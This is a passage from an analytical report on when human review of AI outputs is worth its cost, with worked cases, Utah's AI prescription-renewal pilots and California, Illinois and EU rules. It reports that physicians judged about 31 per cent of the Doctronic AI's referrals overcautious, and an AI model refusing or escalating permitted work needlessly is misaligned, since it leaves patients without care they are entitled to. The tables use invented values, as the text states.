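When *H* is 100, four uses are enough to justify review. A word on a child's display will easily be used more than four times, but a passing remark in a chat will not, so only the word justifies review, even if the same model produced both with the same fault rate.

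### Weak reviewers and urgent messages

A low detection rate can make review not worthwhile. In the last row of the table, review prevents 5 units of harm because the reviewer catches half of the faults. If the reviewer caught only a tenth, review would prevent 1 unit and still cost 1.51. The break-even detection rate is about 15 per cent. The doctors who checked drafts in Biro's study caught 25 to 35 per cent of the planted errors, which would be enough here. A moderator who has to judge whether "the white one" is the right tablet might well catch less than 15 per cent. It would then be better to find a more knowledgeable reviewer than to drop the review, because the potential harm is just as large.

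Urgency can also reverse the result. If the user needs to speak now and waiting costs 5 units instead of 0.5, the cost of review rises to about 6 units, more than the 5 it prevents. The case for reviewing the output with a hundred uses is much less sensitive to such changes. It would hold until the detection rate fell below 2.5 per cent or the cost of waiting rose above 48 units. People also tend to prepare such outputs in advance, when waiting costs almost nothing.

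An output that passes the rule is worth reviewing, but it may still be too dangerous to use. The expected harm remaining after review is *p* · (1 − *d*) · *n* · *H*, which is another 5 units in the last row. If the output is worth less to the user than this remaining harm, the service should not deliver it, even after review.

The rule has no term for lost privacy or authorship. A service can add an estimate of that loss to the right side, but when the words are the user's own, her refusal should be decisive. The rule also adds up losses to different people, such as a minute of the daughter's time and the possible loss of her father's health. A company that counts only the harm it might have to pay for will set *H* too low and review too little.

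Few services will know all eight numbers. They can estimate the fault rate by reading a sample and the detection rate by planting errors. They can then try the lowest and highest plausible value of each. If the review order stays the same, they don't need more precise measurements.

### Five cases

The values in this table are again invented. They show how different kinds of output can lead to different answers.

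| Output | *p* | *d* | *n* | *H* | *C* | *W* | *r* | *B* | Harm prevented | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New symbol | 0.10 | 0.5 | 500 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 50 | 22 |
| Tutoring message | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Medication advice, dementia | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 5 | 0.02 | 5 | 40 | 7 |
| Suggested phrase | 0.20 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.06 | 5.5 |
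| Reply to someone in distress | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.05 | 20 | 25 | 7 |

**A new symbol.** Each use of a bad symbol does little harm, but a child may use it 500 times. The therapist should review it, with help from AAC users and from someone who knows the child's language. About half of the loss in the table comes from false rejection, because a good symbol the therapist rejects would also have been used 500 times. Keeping rejected symbols on file for a colleague to check would reduce that loss. If nobody can review the symbol this week, the child can use a photograph or an existing library symbol in the meantime.

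**A tutoring message.** At these values, checking every message for mistakes is not worthwhile. However, tutors in the first Eedi trial changed about a quarter of the drafts, mostly to improve the pacing or wording. If all of those drafts count as faulty and a tutor fixes 80 per cent of the faults, review is worthwhile once each fault causes about two units of harm. A pupil who gives up on a chat in frustration may lose more than two minutes of learning, so the decision depends mainly on how much pacing matters to that pupil.

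If a maths tutor is on call, they should review the messages. Otherwise the service can send a hint that a teacher has already approved, and pass anything that suggests distress or abuse to the school's safeguarding staff. The decision is easier for a worksheet that goes to 30 pupils. With the same fault rate and harm, a two-minute check prevents 3 units of harm, which would justify the time.

**Medication advice for a person with dementia.** Such requests are not rare, since about half of the 45 people Meng and colleagues studied had used medical question-answering assistants. The daughter is the right person to check whether her father has had his tablet, and a pharmacist is the right person to check whether he can safely take it late. Even if reviewers detect 80 per cent of errors, 10 units of expected harm remain. The chatbot should therefore not write dosing advice if a pill dispenser's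 log or a fixed answer is enough.

If neither reviewer is available, he should get a pharmacist-approved message for that medicine, with an out-of-hours phone number. Telling him to wait is not safe for every medicine, because missing a dose can also be dangerous. For a man with mild impairment who keeps track of his own tablets, *H* is smaller and review would take away more independence, so the same review may not be justified.

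The woman with ALS should review the phrases her device suggests in conversation. Her husband cannot know which one she means, so his detection rate is low, and the conversation moves on while he checks. She can refuse a bad suggestion without anyone else being available, which keeps the harm small. If her device spoke without waiting for her to confirm, *H* would be much higher, but the remedy would be to restore her confirmation rather than add his.

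Phrases she stores to reuse are different because she may say them hundreds of times. She and her therapist can review them together when nobody is waiting for an answer.

When someone in distress messages a chatbot late at night, a trained crisis worker on duty should check the chatbot's reply before it is sent. A relative may be asleep, frightened or part of the problem. The table assumes a wait of five minutes. If each minute of waiting does one unit of harm, review stops being worthwhile after about 23 minutes. OpenAI's one-hour target for its Trusted Contact reviews would be far too long to hold back a reply.

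While a person reads the conversation, the service can immediately send a message that clinicians have already approved, with a crisis line number, instead of an unchecked reply. Reviewing that message once protects everyone who later receives it, so *n* may be in the thousands and even a slow, expensive review is worthwhile.

Two of the chatbots that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed used related designs. The generative version of Woebot took its answers from a curated library and used the model only to fill gaps. TeaBot, which helps people question distorted thoughts, could decline to answer when its classifier had low confidence. But the reviewers judged that most of the crisis referral procedures they found were underdeveloped, so a service cannot assume that the product it buys has a good one.

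### Reducing review in stages

A service that starts by reviewing everything can use the results to decide when to review less, but it first has to adjust the fault count for those its reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers corrected 3 outputs in 1,000 and caught 30 per cent of the errors the service planted. The true fault rate is then probably about 10 in 1,000. Basing the decision on the uncorrected rate of 3 would make review look less than a third as useful as it is.

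The service should decide in advance what result, over how many outputs, would justify reducing review, and what result would restore full review. A team that chooses the threshold after seeing its results can easily choose one it has already met. Each kind of output needs its own threshold, since a chatbot may be reliable about appointments but unreliable about medicines.

The next stage is usually to review every output after delivery, and the stage after that is to audit a random sample. Sampling can estimate a steady fault rate with few reviews, but it is slow to detect a sudden change. Suppose a service sends 1,000 outputs a month and an update raises the rate of serious faults to 1 per cent, so that ten dangerous outputs go out in the first month. A 5 per cent sample has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If reviewers catch half of the faults they see, the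 chance that they catch any of the ten is about 22 per cent.

Full review should therefore resume whenever the model, its instructions or its sources of information change. The service needs to record which version produced each output and ask its supplier not to change the version without notice. It can shorten the new review by first running the updated model on cases that people have already checked and reading the answers that differ. This would expose some new faults before users saw them, but not faults in kinds of request that those cases do not cover.

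A change in the user can matter as much as a change in the model. If a man's memory gets worse, *H* rises even though the chatbot makes no more mistakes than before.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has tried this kind of staged reduction with real prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test an AI product. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician had already written. A wrong renewal can last 90 days, so *n* is about 90 for a daily tablet.

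The patient first proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system checks the prescription against pharmacy records and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent health changes. It then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. If the system refuses a renewal, the patient can get a free video consultation, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). A wrong refusal therefore causes some delay but need not leave the patient without medicine.

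Utah's signed agreement with Doctronic, published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), sets out three phases of physician review. A physician licensed in Utah reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

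Two later pilots in Utah follow the same pattern. Legion's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines (Utah Department of Commerce briefing), and Nolla's issues first prescriptions for acne (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026).

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, by two physicians independently |
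| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Later review | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | 10% a month, plus every escalation or side effect |
| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | 95% |

Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. Legion and Nolla have pass marks set in advance. Nolla also needs written approval from the state and no serious adverse events. Its first stage has only 100 patients, so even no serious events would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per cent.

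The first 250 patients are also few for the range of medicines Doctronic handles. Its original list has 192 drugs, which averages fewer than two patients per drug, so some drugs could leave the first phase without a single review. The agreement counts patients across all drugs, although Axios, citing Politico, reported a much stronger requirement of 250 prescriptions in each drug class.

#### The first five months

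TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases. The reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. The AI passed the other 28 per cent of cases to a physician, who considered 31 per cent of these referrals overcautious. So in every 100 requests, physicians questioned about six or seven recommendations and considered about nine referrals unnecessary.

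A second physician then reviewed the recommendations that the first had queried. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases. The second review could only raise this figure, because it did not include renewals that the first physician had approved. A fairer test would also send a random sample of those renewals to a second physician.

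Doctronic's first figure, 91 per cent, would fail the pass marks for both of the other pilots. Its second, 97 per cent, would pass Nolla's but fail Legion's, which is 98 per cent. Pilots therefore need to define agreement in advance, as well as set the pass mark. Legion's mark may also be unrealistic if physicians often disagree among themselves. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical licensing board, reported that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as with each other. If clinicians agree with each other roughly nine times in ten, even another physician would fail Legion's test. Counting only disagreements that could hurt the patient would be more useful.

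Utah Department of Commerce officials wrote in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk from the disagreements as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. Officials did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

#### What agreement can hide

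The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, objected that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use without a physician. The objection is strong, because a careless reviewer also agrees with the AI. If 2 per cent of the AI's recommendations were faulty, and physicians caught 30 per cent of the faults and never queried a sound recommendation, they would query only 0.6 per cent of all recommendations. The agreement rate would be 99.4 per cent, enough to pass even Legion's second test, but 14 faulty renewals in every 1,000 would go through.

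Agreement also depends on what the reviewer can see. The physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. Doctronic's list includes donepezil and memantine, which treat Alzheimer's disease. A patient who has forgotten fainting last week may tell the AI that nothing has changed, and a physician who reads that answer has good reason to approve the renewal. For these patients, calling a relative might reveal more than having a second physician review the same information.

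The same physicians work for the company whose product they are judging. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine*, Stanford Health Policy's summary of a commentary by health law professor Michelle Mello, criticised the lack of a plan for an independent evaluation. The state's slides show that it has since started such an evaluation, and they list changes to the pilot, including clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug.

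#### Moving to less review

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused, saying a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That applies only to the first phase. The board's concern about renewals without a physician will matter more later, when the AI issues them before any physician review.

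Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. A longer first phase takes more of physicians' time but gives the state more evidence. Officials said they were in no hurry to make the AI less overcautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals.

Such tuning should bring back full review, because the physicians checked a system that approved fewer borderline cases. Yet the review phases in Doctronic's agreement depend on the number of patients so far and don't restart after an update. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it got at first. The state can modify or cancel the pilot at any time, so it could add a restart without waiting for a new agreement.

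A service also has to plan for the hours when nobody is working. In Legion's pilot, the AI must stop and pass the case to a clinician if a patient shows signs of suicidal thoughts. But TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent cases only have to reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. With eight-hour working days, a case flagged on Friday night might not reach the queue until Wednesday evening. That delay may be acceptable for a question about a renewal, but someone thinking about suicide needs a crisis line immediately.

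### What three laws count as review

California, Illinois and the European Union all give human review a role in law, but each asks for something different.

#### California

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. They must tell the patient that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. In a phone call, the disclaimer must come at both the start and the end. A paper from the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed these duties as existing law in August 2026.

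Under Section 1339.75 of the California Health and Safety Code, both duties do not apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The provider does not have to correct anything, spend a minimum time on it or show that they can find errors. The Medical Board of California (2024) noted that it can act against physicians who break the law, but according to the legal site LexBlog, the law does not regulate what the messages contain.

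Under this exemption, review replaces disclosure. If a doctor reads a draft and misses the signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, as most of the doctors in Biro's study did, the parent gets a faulty message with no warning that AI wrote it. A clinic could keep the disclaimer anyway, which is easy and may prompt a parent to ask a question. The law also does not cover a man at home who asks a general-purpose chatbot about his tablets, because the chatbot's maker is not his clinic.

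#### Illinois

Illinois passed its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. The law firm Hooper Lundy describes it as one of the first laws to explicitly prohibit AI in therapeutic decision-making. A licensed professional may still use AI to generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans, but only if they review and approve them. This requirement is stronger than California's because the professional must accept the result as well as read it, and remains responsible for it.

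Review does not make every use of AI legal. The professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients directly, or detect their emotions or mental states. A therapist could therefore approve an AI-drafted treatment plan but could not leave a chatbot to counsel the client. The law is less clear about a service in which a therapist approves each message before the client sees it, because the AI would not be communicating with the client directly.

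Illinois does not test whether professionals can spot a bad recommendation. It relies on their licence and on penalties for breaking the rules.

#### The European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes some AI in education and many medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. They must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

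Article 14 requires oversight of a system rather than approval of each output. It requires two people to verify a result only for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. A tutoring service could therefore comply by having a supervisor watch several chats and step in when needed, provided the supervisor has enough information and authority. Many of the products in the five cases, such as a tool that suggests phrases, may not count as high-risk.

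The duties are also not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses the Act lists, such as grading students, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 comes closest to addressing missed errors, but it sets no minimum detection rate. Awareness is also weak protection, since flawed advice lowered the scores of even the doctors trained in AI in the Pakistani trial. Regulators could leave the review method to providers but require them to report how many planted errors of the most harmful kinds their reviewers correct.
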